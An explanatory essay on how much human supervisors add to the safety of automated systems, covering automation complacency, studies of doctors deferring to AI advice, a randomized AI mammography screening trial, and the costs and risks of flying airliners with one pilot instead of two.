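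Bainbridge wrote that it is impossible for even highly motivated people to watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The evidence came from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth, who in the 1940s had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report every double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. They still caught most of them, so "impossible" is too strong. However, Mackworth's watchers had dozens of signals to find in a session, while the supervisor of a reliable machine may wait years for one.

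People tend to check an automated system less as it proves reliable, which is called automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in 1993 by giving people two tasks to do by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system managed the engines. People caught fewer than half as many of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant as when its reliability kept changing. They did much better when watching the system was their only task. Complacency therefore depends partly on what else a person has to do, which matters for supervisors who also do paperwork or help passengers, or who watch many AI agents at once.

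Checking less can be a reasonable choice for the supervisor. If a machine fails once in a million operations, a supervisor who looks away for a minute will almost certainly not miss a failure, and each uneventful shift confirms that. An employer who wants the rare failure caught is asking for effort that the supervisor will hardly ever see rewarded.

Radiologists who read scans with AI are operators, not supervisors, but they face the same temptation to defer to the machine, so recent studies of them give some idea of how large these effects can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated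 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No patient's health depended on the answers, and real systems make far fewer mistakes than this one did, so the size of the drop may be different in hospitals. It could be larger or smaller, since a system that makes fewer mistakes also gives people fewer reasons to distrust it.

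An eye-tracking study in the same review comes closer to measuring r. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 sets of scans with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without AI and only 39% with it. An analyst who used the readers' results without AI to predict how well they would catch the AI's mistakes would overestimate r by almost a factor of two. The exact figures are uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

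Skill also declines. Bainbridge warned that experienced operators may lose their skill after years of monitoring. She added that the supervisors of the time relied on skills they had learned by doing the job manually, which their successors would never have the chance to do. Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, which covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In 1,443 procedures done without the AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and three months is too short to show whether the decline lasts.

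### What helps supervisors stay ready

Training people to distrust the machine doesn't always stop it from misleading them. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with help from a language model. The half who received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the other half. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the harm from bad suggestions, only that it didn't eliminate it. Experience helps somewhat, judging by the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, though even the most experienced rated fewer than half the scans correctly after bad advice.

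Regular practice has better support. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or using a simulator if that was impractical. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a version of this by returning an automated monitoring task to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards, people were better at noticing the automation's failures. But if people do the task less safely than the machine, each period of practice adds a little to h.

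Keeping a log is of limited help in keeping supervisors alert, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they mean. Making the machine fail more often would keep people alert but would also teach them not to trust it. A safer method is to add harmless test signals, as airports do by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The employer can also measure how often the supervisor notices these signals, though this is little evidence of whether the person could deal with a real emergency.

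Bainbridge proposed an alarm to address the limits of attention, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails. Alarms raise r if they find faults that a person would overlook. An alarm that triggers an automatic stop may prevent the same harm with nobody watching, and so lower q instead.

Some airlines and researchers use short memorised routines for the moments after a surprise, though these cannot help a supervisor who never noticed the failure. Landman and colleagues developed one called COOL, which stands for "calm down, observe, outline, lead". According to Sarter and colleagues, research suggests that such mnemonics improve pilots' decisions in startling situations.

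### Harm that the supervisor causes

A supervisor can rescue the system only when it fails, but can cause harm in any operation. If a machine fails once in a million operations, even a tiny chance of the supervisor causing harm, h, is worth measuring. The most familiar kind of harm is a wrong override. In 2015, shortly after TransAsia Airways Flight 235 took off from Taipei, a faulty control unit cut thrust from one of the aircraft's two engines. The crew misread the problem and shut down the other engine, which was working. The aircraft crashed into a river, killing 43 of the 58 people on board.

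Whether an accident like this counts towards h depends on what would have flown the plane otherwise. If the alternative is an automatic system that could have climbed away on one engine, the crew caused the crash, and it counts towards h. If the alternative is an autopilot that would have disengaged at the first fault, the crash would have happened anyway, and the crew's failure to prevent it lowers r. Investigators' findings of "human error" cover both cases, so they don't give h directly.

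Supervisors may also overrule a machine because they are bored or want to keep their skills. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. People can also be less accurate than the machine. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult diagnoses, some with access to the AI model GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with access and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though they didn't test this. If the doctors had supervised GPT-4 and replaced its answers with their own, they would have made the results worse.

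Distraction is harder to see in the records. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which adding a computer aid made performance worse, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. A supervisor can do similar damage by repeatedly interrupting someone to ask for information, or by stopping a machine at a dangerous moment to investigate a false alarm.

Finally, a person who can intervene can also do harm on purpose. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Such acts are rare. *Inadvertent Errors* (Wilson 2016) reports that suicide accounted for fewer than 0.3% of 2,758 fatal aviation accidents in the United States over ten years, and none involved an airline flight. But Δ can also be very small in a safe industry, so an analyst shouldn't leave out deliberate harm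 just because it is rare.

### The claim of 157,000 interventions per accident

The best-known figure for the value of human pilots comes from Jon Holbrook, a NASA researcher, who calculates that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every time that pilot error contributes to an accident (Holbrook 2021, in the proceedings of the *21st International Symposium on Aviation Psychology*). Barshi (2023) shows the arithmetic in a set of NASA slides, *Learning from what goes well*. Between 2007 and 2016 the world's airliners made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents, meaning crashes that destroyed the aircraft or killed somebody. Investigators had linked human error to up to 80% of accidents, which gives 310 accidents. A 2013 report by an American working group on cockpit automation found that pilots manage malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, which gives 48.8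 million flights, or about 157,000 for each of the 310 accidents.

| Flights, 2007–2016 | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots managed a malfunction, or human error contributed to an accident | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |

Dividing 48,799,922 by 310 gives about 157,000. Holbrook mainly wanted to show how much safety researchers miss by studying only failures, and the table shows this. Pilots' unions have used the number differently. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published in the American union's magazine, includes both the number and an appeal to keep two pilots in every cockpit. BALPA, the British union, argues that the true number of successful interventions is probably far higher, because the estimate covers only malfunctions.

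Most of the 48.8 million malfunctions would not have ended in an accident, so the figure doesn't measure how much risk pilots remove. If every intervention had prevented an accident, one flight in five would have crashed without one. Airliners have spare systems, and for many faults pilots only need to follow a checklist or flip a switch.

The comparison is also uneven because it counts every malfunction that pilots managed, however minor, but only those mistakes that contributed to an accident. KUNC (2011), an American public radio station, reported that a study group advising the Federal Aviation Administration had found manual flying errors on one in four normal flights. At that rate, the same 244 million departures would include 61 million flights with an error, compared with 48.8 million with a managed malfunction. This doesn't show that pilots do more harm than good, since most of those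 errors were harmless too. Both counts are of little use without knowing how many of the actions changed the outcome.

If one in 157,000 interventions prevents an accident, pilots prevent as many accidents as human error contributes to. At one in 100,000, they would have prevented 488 accidents over the ten years, more than the 388 that happened. Even if pilots had caused all 310 of the accidents involving human error, the net reduction would be 178 accidents, or about seven per ten million flights. At one in a million, they would have prevented only 49.

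So pilots could be extremely valuable even if only one in every 100,000 interventions made a difference to safety. Nobody has measured the true fraction, but it doesn't need to be large. The 310 also overstates h, because it includes accidents that began with a failure the crew didn't fix. These are good reasons to think that the crew as a whole reduces the risk, but they provide no estimate of what the second pilot adds to the first, which is what the unions' campaign is about.

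### Five ways to measure the difference

Incident records are the cheapest source of evidence, and they show what kinds of rescue are possible. Sarter and colleagues examined 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome, including one in which passengers who were pilots helped to land the plane. But these cases were all successes, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Routine rescues are also likely to go unreported, because people regard adapting to small disturbances as part of the job, as *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) found in interviews with pilots and air traffic controllers.

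Experimenters can measure r directly in a simulator because they decide when the machine fails. European researchers have used simulators to study pilots flying alone. A few dozen simulated failures can give a usable estimate of r, whereas real operations might take decades to produce as many. However, people in a test expect something to happen, which makes the estimate less reliable.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, with a test in which half the scans showed cancer. Radiologists had caught 61% of 379 cancers in ordinary screening, but they caught 81% when the same scans were used in the test. False alarms on healthy scans also rose, from 2% to 33%. The test therefore exaggerated both how often people rescue and how often they interfere. To get a realistic r, an experimenter would have to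 hide a few failures among many hours of normal operation, which is expensive.

Engineers who can't run such tests often turn to human reliability tables. In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published a handbook for the US nuclear regulator with estimated error rates for tasks such as reading a dial or choosing a switch, and adjustments for stress and experience. They also included formulas for cases where one person's judgment depends on another's. Suppose a second checker working alone would miss 10% of errors. If their judgment depends heavily on the first checker's, the formula gives a (1 + 0.1) / 2, or 55%, chance that they will miss an error the first checker missed. To use the tables, an analyst has to consider every step of a rescue, but the error rates rest heavily on expert judgment. The tables are therefore better for comparing two designs than for establishing the exact share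 of failures a supervisor catches.

Comparing staffed operations with unstaffed ones measures Δ in the real world, with all three terms included, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Companies usually withdraw staff first where the equipment is new and the work is easy, so unstaffed operations may look safer even if the staff were useful. In the Michigan fraud system from the previous section, accusations that a human reviewed were wrong half as often as automatic ones, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of claim. Comparing the same operation before and after its staffing changes avoids some of these problems but adds others, because equipment, traffic and weather also change.

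Randomly assigning supervisors to some operations and not others should roughly even out any other differences between the two groups. Such trials are rare because few employers will withdraw a safety measure at random and most harmful failures are too infrequent for a trial of practical size to measure. Breast screening is an exception because cancer is common enough to count and there is already a second human check that a trial can remove.

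### A randomized trial of a second human check

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read each low- or intermediate-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the standard group.

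The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or roughly 82 cancers and 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new system if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, just met that test.

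Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women were treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

This is good evidence that a screening service can give up much of its second human check if it adds suitable software. It doesn't support removing the remaining radiologist. It also doesn't show how much the second radiologist contributes, because the AI group gained software at the same time as it lost much of the second check. Testing that would require a group with one radiologist and no AI, which would probably be unethical given how many cancers the second reader finds.

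The 20% limit is also a choice about how much risk to accept. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Whether a possible increase of 0.28 per 1,000 is acceptable depends on how the harm from each later diagnosis compares with the value of the radiologists' time. A trial like this could use the break-even formula to set the limit at the increase in harm that would cancel the savings.

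Few other fields could repeat the experiment. At the accident rate in Holbrook's calculation, an airline trial would need about 58 million flights in each group for the standard group to have an expected 93 accidents. The two groups together would equal almost five years of the world's jet traffic.

### How many clean operations are enough

Where failures are this rare, a company may have nothing to show but a long run without any. The rule of three turns such a run into a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n operations in a row without a failure is:

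(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a system fails with probability p on each operation, its chance of completing n operations without a failure falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore produce a run without failures less than one time in twenty, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on p. After 1,000 operations without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

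To show that a system fails fewer than 3 times in ten million operations, a company needs about ten million operations without a failure. At 100,000 operations a year, that takes a century. A hundred identical machines could do it in a year if they work in similar conditions and the software stays the same. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of operations, so the company would need almost 16 million operations to support the same claim. A major software update may mean starting again, because the earlier record was for different software.

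Accident statistics also make it hard for a company to tell whether a change has worked. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, in a system with one fatal accident per ten million operations, the effect of a safety measure could take up to six years to show. Many other things will have changed by then, so any improvement may not be due to the measure.

A harm-free record is weaker evidence of a machine's safety when a supervisor was on duty, because the supervisor may have caught some of its failures. Ten million supervised operations without harm put the upper bound on q × (1 − r) + h at 3 in ten million. If the supervisor would have caught 60% of failures, q itself could be as high as 7.5 in ten million. The company can get a tighter bound on q if it has a complete log showing that the supervisor never needed to intervene, because then the 3/n bound applies to q directly.

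The rule also shows why r takes less time to test than q. If a supervisor handles all 30 simulated failures in a test, we can be 95% confident that r is at least about 90% under those conditions. Running 30 simulated failures might take a few weeks. It is harder to make the test resemble real working conditions, such as a quiet night shift in the supervisor's tenth year.

Since Δ can't be larger than q, an upper bound on q can sometimes settle the decision without measuring r or h. The break-even risk reduction for the invented $2 million post was 2 in ten million. Fifteen million operations in which the machine never needed help would show with 95% confidence that q is below that figure, and the company could withdraw the post on cost-benefit grounds. If the post cost only $200,000, the company would need 150 million such operations.

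## Airliners: what the second pilot is worth

Long-distance airliners of the 1940s could have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios let the pilots talk to controllers themselves, and electronic navigation replaced the navigator. The flight engineer lasted longest. In 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new airliners, which monitored their own engines and systems, and two pilots soon became the standard crew.

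The second pilot is harder to replace because much of the job is watching the other pilot. One pilot flies or manages the autopilot, while the other works the radio, reads out checklists and looks for mistakes. Both supervise the automation and each other. A lone pilot would have to do all the work, with nobody to check it or to take over if the pilot collapsed.

European rules, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) helps write, require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Three main proposals would change this.

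The most modest proposal is to leave one pilot alone at the controls during the cruise, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). One pilot sleeps for about two hours while the other watches the autopilot, and both are at the controls for take-off and landing. Very long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can rest, and manufacturers hope that two pilots could manage some of these flights by taking turns resting. A bigger change would be single-pilot operations (SiPO), with one pilot from take-off to landing and nobody else on board who can fly. The last proposal is to have no pilot at all.

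### The break-even for a second pilot

The calculation is simplest for a short flight with a single pilot. Suppose a first officer costs an airline $210,000 a year and flies 700 hours, which is $300 an hour, or $600 for a two-hour flight. If the aircraft carries 140 people and a crash kills them all, the loss at the American value of a statistical life is about $2 billion, leaving out the aircraft. With no other benefits, the break-even risk reduction is:

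Δ* = $600 / $2 billion = 3 in ten million

The airline association IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or 1.7 per ten million. That rate includes only the accidents that two pilots failed to prevent, so it doesn't limit how many the second pilot prevents. The second pilot breaks even if flying with one would raise the rate by 3, to 4.7 per ten million, which is nearly triple the 2024 rate.

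A $2 billion loss is also too high for a typical fatal accident, because many people survive. The seven fatal accidents in 2024 killed an average of 35 people on board, 244 in total. At that average, the loss is about $500 million, and the second pilot would have to prevent 12 fatal accidents per ten million flights. A single year is weak evidence for either number, since IATA counted only one fatal accident in 2023.

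Holbrook's calculation doesn't show what the second pilot adds to the first, so it is easier to begin with the one event where that contribution is obvious.

### If the only pilot collapses

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. They don't give a unit, but a table in *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier part of the same study, gives the estimates per hour of flight. One in a million is the upper estimate, and the lower estimate for pilots aged 55 to 64 is about 0.06 in a million.

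The two estimates differ so much because nobody has good records of pilots collapsing in flight. Both are based on rates of cardiovascular disease in the general population, adjusted because airline pilots are healthier than average. The lower estimate uses deaths, which leaves out people who collapse and survive. The upper estimate uses hospital admissions, many of which don't begin with a sudden collapse.

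At the upper estimate, a lone pilot has a 2 in a million chance of collapsing during a two-hour flight. If every collapse led to a crash, collapses alone would cause more than ten times as many fatal accidents per flight as airlines had in 2024. The expected loss would be $4,000 per flight, so a second pilot would clearly be worth the $600.

Now suppose the aircraft can land itself. If it succeeds with probability s, lone flying breaks even when:

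20 × (1 − s) = 3

This gives s = 85%. Success includes noticing that the pilot has collapsed, choosing an airport, getting there and landing. Flight length doesn't matter as long as the airline pays by the hour, because the cost of the second pilot and the chance of a collapse then both rise in proportion to it.

The other inputs make a large difference. In the table, each row changes one of them and leaves the rest at their starting values.

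| Input changed | New value | Automatic landing success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85% |
| Second pilot's cost per hour | $150 | 92.5% |
| Second pilot's cost per hour | $600 | 70% |
| Loss from a crash | $4 billion (280 people) | 92.5% |
| Loss from a crash | $410 million (140 people at the British value) | 27% |
| Collapses per million hours | 0.52 (upper estimate, ages 45–54) | 71% |
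| Collapses per million hours | 0.45 (a published rate for medical incapacitation in flight) | 67% |
| Collapses per million hours | 0.06 (lower estimate, ages 55–64) | None |
| Collapses per million hours | 0.06 (upper estimate, ages 25–44) | None |

In the last two rows, the expected loss from a pilot's sudden collapse is about $120 an hour even if the aircraft can't land itself, so protection against collapse doesn't justify paying $300 an hour for a second pilot. A cost-benefit case for two pilots then needs evidence that the second one also prevents other accidents.

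To meet a rule requiring equivalent safety, the automatic system would have to succeed much more than 85% of the time. In simulator tests of uncomplicated incapacitations, the second pilot took over successfully in 399 of 400 cases. The system would have to match that 99.75% success rate, however much money the airline saved.

Records from real flights also support having a second pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite American data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot was incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The comparison exaggerates the difference if charter pilots' collapses were more likely to be recorded when they ended in a crash. Also, none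 of those aircraft could land themselves in an emergency. Still, by the rule of three, 51 safe landings out of 51 suggest that a second pilot succeeds at least 94% of the time.

Medical standards already rely on this. Under the "1% rule", which many regulators use as a guide, a pilot can keep flying with up to a 1% chance of incapacitation a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The rule assumes that a tenth of each flight is critical, because the aircraft is near the ground, and that the second pilot fails to save the aircraft in one in a hundred collapses during that time. The chance of a crash is then:

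1 in a million × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in a billion per hour

With no second pilot and no automatic landing, the same medical standard could allow a thousand times as many crashes. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), published by ALPA, the American pilots' union, therefore calls for a new way to assess medical risk before airlines leave one pilot alone, even just in cruise. It gives 60 as an age limit for certifying pilots to fly alone in this way.

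### Illness that nobody notices

A pilot can become confused, drowsy or slow while still sitting upright and answering the radio. This subtle incapacitation is harder to count than sudden collapse but far more common. European pilots surveyed for the EASA study reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is 2,000 times the upper estimate for sudden collapse.

The survey didn't define the term, and many of these cases were probably just tiredness. Airlines and unions distributed the survey, so pilots with strong views or memorable stories may have been more likely to answer. But at $300 an hour and $2 billion a crash, a second pilot covers the cost if only one in about 13,000 such episodes would have destroyed the aircraft with a single pilot aboard.

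In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated. That is fast enough in cruise, but much too slow just before landing. Machines can't yet detect incapacitation as well as pilots can. Some Boeing aircraft display a message if the pilots haven't touched certain controls for a set time, but a healthy pilot may not need to touch them during a normal cruise. Cameras are less reliable when pilots wear sunglasses or the light changes. Electrodes are more accurate for some purposes, but pilots are unlikely to accept wearing them, and European privacy law may prevent airlines from collecting medical data.

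A second pilot doesn't always help, because the same cause can disable both. SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation* describes a flight on which both pilots were asleep. The aircraft flew more than 200 nautical miles and was out of contact with controllers for almost half an hour before the captain woke up. In 2005 both pilots of a Helios Airways flight lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and everyone on board died. An automatic system that works without oxygen could be more useful in such cases than another person.

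### Can the aircraft land itself?

Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s, mainly to cope with fog. The pilots still choose the runway, set up the approach, lower the landing gear and watch for faults, so these landings don't show what would happen if nobody were at the controls.

Garmin's Autoland, a newer system for small aircraft that American regulators first approved in 2020, picks an airport, tells controllers what it is doing, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. Garmin reported its first use in a real emergency in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure and the system landed it successfully near Denver. According to the operator, the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but chose to leave the system in control. The landing therefore didn't test the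 system with an incapacitated pilot.

One success is very little evidence of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 85% of the time, engineers need 19 successes in a row. To show that it matches the second pilot's 99.75%, they need about 1,200. They can run these tests in simulators, or in real aircraft with pilots ready to take over. But the tests need to include bad weather, damaged equipment and closed airports, because that is when a second pilot would be most useful.

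During take-off and landing, the system would have to detect the pilot's collapse almost instantly. Rutten and colleagues conclude that an airliner with a single pilot would in practice have to be capable of almost fully autonomous flight, and that the pilot would add value by making decisions when something unexpected happens. This weakens the economic case for keeping one pilot rather than none, because once an aircraft is good enough to manage without the second pilot, there is also much less harm left for the first to prevent.

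Another option is to put the second pilot on the ground. A ground pilot who helped one flight from start to finish would cost about as much as a first officer and find it harder to communicate with the pilot on board. One person who watched several flights and helped whichever needed it would be cheaper. But the link to the aircraft would have to be reliable and secure, and the ground pilot would have to go from boredom to handling an emergency in a few seconds. Bad weather or a software fault could also mean that several flights needed help at once.

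### What happened in the simulators

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led EASA's study of whether flying with one pilot in cruise could be as safe as flying with two. The study included two simulator experiments, one on waking up and the other on making decisions alone.

Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe the first in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*. Five crews came to an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany at three in the morning, after about three and a half hours' sleep. Half an hour into the simulated flight, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat, leaving the captain to fly alone. For two crews, this lasted the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

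The newly woken crews carried out the urgent steps about as fast as the others. On average, they released the second fire extinguisher 2 minutes after the fire began, compared with 1.8 minutes for the others. They took longer to clear the warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, but that step wasn't urgent and one slow crew accounted for most of the difference. But in one of the three crews, the first officer didn't feel fit to act, and the captain had to do both jobs.

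Earlier research found that grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. It affects accuracy more than speed, but the experiment mostly measured speed. The first officers whose sleep the researchers recorded also woke from light sleep, which probably helped them perform better.

The fatigue of the pilot who stayed awake may have been the bigger problem. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, and several thought they had briefly nodded off. They weren't allowed coffee, and some moved around less than usual to avoid waking their colleague. No crew flew the same trip with both pilots awake throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the fatigue came from being alone and how much from getting up in the middle of the night.

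Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) report the second experiment in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one, a passenger became ill and eventually had a heart attack, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The captain left the cockpit while the other pilot flew alone. To allow for sleep inertia, the captain was not supposed to help until 15 minutes after being called back.

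In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot started a diversion without waiting for the captain. In four of those, the crew chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. One lone pilot had headed for Lisbon, overlooking a notice that part of its runway operation was closed. Strong winds later shut the airport completely. He realised his mistake only when he explained the plan to the captain.

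This shows how a cross-check can expose an error through conversation, without the captain needing to know the answer. But in another crew, it was the captain who first chose Lisbon and missed the notice. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing distance calculation, although it was still working, and flew about another hour to reach a longer runway in London. The researchers couldn't tell whether the crews left it out deliberately, but if it was an error, having two pilots didn't prevent it.

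Four corrections in eight diversions is a lot, but it isn't an estimate of Δ, because a poor choice of airport rarely ends in a crash. There were also, again, no runs with two pilots throughout to show how often an ordinary crew would have chosen badly at first. The experiment does show that a lone pilot can make a mistake that a colleague would correct, even in a modern aircraft with the autopilot working.

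It also showed that a rule that seems safe when written can fail in the cockpit. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain didn't fully observe the 15-minute wait. Several pilots called the wait artificial, and a captain seems unlikely to sit quietly while a first officer deals with a double hydraulic failure. Some lone pilots also put off an urgent decision until the captain could take part.

### Why EASA was not convinced

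In their final report, published in June 2025, Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot in cruise is as safe as flying with two. Besides incapacitation, sleep inertia and the missing cross-check, they were concerned about fatigue and toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go to the toilet every two hours or so on average, and the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half. If they couldn't wait, a colleague who had only just woken up would be in charge.

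A sudden loss of cabin pressure is the most dangerous of these scenarios. At 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can think clearly for about 15 to 30 seconds. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. The aircraft could begin an emergency descent by itself, but the two pilots would no longer be independent safeguards if one was likely to pass out before being able to help.

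The study stopped short of finding the idea unsafe. Airbus and other manufacturers told the researchers that new aircraft would have systems to monitor the pilot, reduce workload and support handovers, but they didn't give enough detail to assess those systems. The study therefore started from present cockpits. That is reasonable for deciding whether to give permission now, because manufacturers have to show that their systems work, but it doesn't establish how safe a cockpit designed for one pilot would be.

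The study's samples were also too small to measure how often problems would happen, although 14 crews are enough to reveal problems that nobody had thought of. Even if all 14 had handled everything perfectly, the upper bound on their failure rate would have been about 20%.

The researchers tested for equivalence, so they didn't ask whether any extra risk would be worth the money saved. A proposal that failed their test could still pass a cost-benefit test, as the difference between 99.75% and 85% shows, or it could fail that test too if it saved little money.

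### How much money is there to save?

The final report's economic chapter reviews an airline's costs, from fuel and maintenance to airport charges, and finds that one-pilot cruising would leave most of them unchanged. Airlines would have to pay for new procedures and some extra training. Manufacturers would have to develop systems to detect incapacitation, keep the aircraft safe afterwards, limit the workload and bring the resting pilot up to date. The chapter doesn't estimate these costs. It predicts no savings because it assumes that the legal limits on pilots' working hours will stay the same.

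If that assumption is right, an airline saves nothing by letting one pilot sleep, because it still needs the same number of pilots. The change would then be worth making only if better rest made the rest of the flight safer. But the same report describes the proposal's aim as reducing the number of pilots on long flights. The chapter doesn't estimate the value of flying with fewer pilots, which is the version manufacturers and airlines would most like.

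Suppose that version let a 12-hour flight with 300 people on board do without a third pilot who costs $300 an hour. It would save $3,600 per flight. The loss from a crash is about $4.3 billion, so the change would break even if it added a little over 8 crashes per ten million flights. If each of the two remaining pilots spends two and a half hours alone, the upper estimate gives 50 collapses per ten million flights. The change would at least break even if, in 83% or more of those cases, the aircraft stayed safe until the sleeping pilot took over.

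This should be much easier than landing an aircraft automatically, because in cruise the autopilot is already flying and a second trained pilot is on board, though the system has to wake them. Simons (2025) warns that a sudden loss of consciousness could be catastrophic if the lone pilot can't wake the other in time. Fatigue and missed errors would add to the risk, and the new equipment would use up some of the $3,600. But incapacitation alone doesn't seem to be enough to make one-pilot cruising a bad bargain.

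Pilots in the A350 experiment pointed out another problem with using the idea to reduce crew numbers. If a flight is legal only because each pilot gets a certain amount of rest, waking one early could leave the crew unable to reach the destination within their permitted hours. A first officer unsure whether a problem is serious would then have a strong reason to let the captain sleep, which would lower the recovery probability.

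Estimates of the savings from removing pilots altogether are much larger. In 2017 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that pilotless aircraft could save the industry about $35 billion a year, including some savings on fuel, insurance and training. Airlines operated about 37 million flights that year, so this is at most about $950 per flight. If a fatal accident causes a $2 billion loss, pilots would be worth keeping as long as together they prevented five such accidents per ten million flights. The earlier example, in which one in 100,000 pilot interventions prevented an accident, gave a net reduction of about seven, so five is not implausible for today's aircraft.

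### The manufacturers and the unions

Manufacturers argue that automation has already made aircraft more resilient and that the same technology can support a lone pilot. In a 2022 presentation, Airbus listed aims that included managing drowsiness, reducing the chance of error and making toilet breaks safe on long flights. Supporters also say that planned sleep would leave pilots fresher for landing. The A320 experiment gave this mixed support. Only one of the two first officers who slept for the full period was clearly less tired than the captain half an hour later.

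*Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, which the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted to the UN's aviation agency in August 2025, makes the case against. The federations argue that a second pilot shares the work, notices errors and can respond to situations that no designer foresaw. They also say that new pilots learn by flying with experienced ones, which would happen less if one of them was asleep. Comparing flights with one and two pilots today wouldn't measure this last benefit. If captains are less skilled in twenty years, r will fall on two-pilot flights as well.

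The federations' position on costs is less clear. They say the proposal comes from a wish to cut labour costs, but also that it would increase airlines' costs. Both can be true if airlines have misjudged the savings, though the paper gives no figures. The federations and the manufacturers both have an interest in the outcome, since the federations represent people whose jobs are at stake and the manufacturers want to sell aircraft that need fewer pilots.

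The unions' strongest argument is that the present system works and nobody has shown that the replacement would. Their claim that automation could never make up for a missing pilot is the weakest, because that depends on how good the automation becomes. The same claim could have been made about the flight engineer, whom automation has since replaced.

Security can be an argument for or against a second pilot. A second pilot may stop a colleague who wants to crash the aircraft, but could also be the one who wants to crash it. Aircraft that can override their pilots or take instructions from the ground would reduce that danger but give hackers a new target.

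### Would passengers get on?

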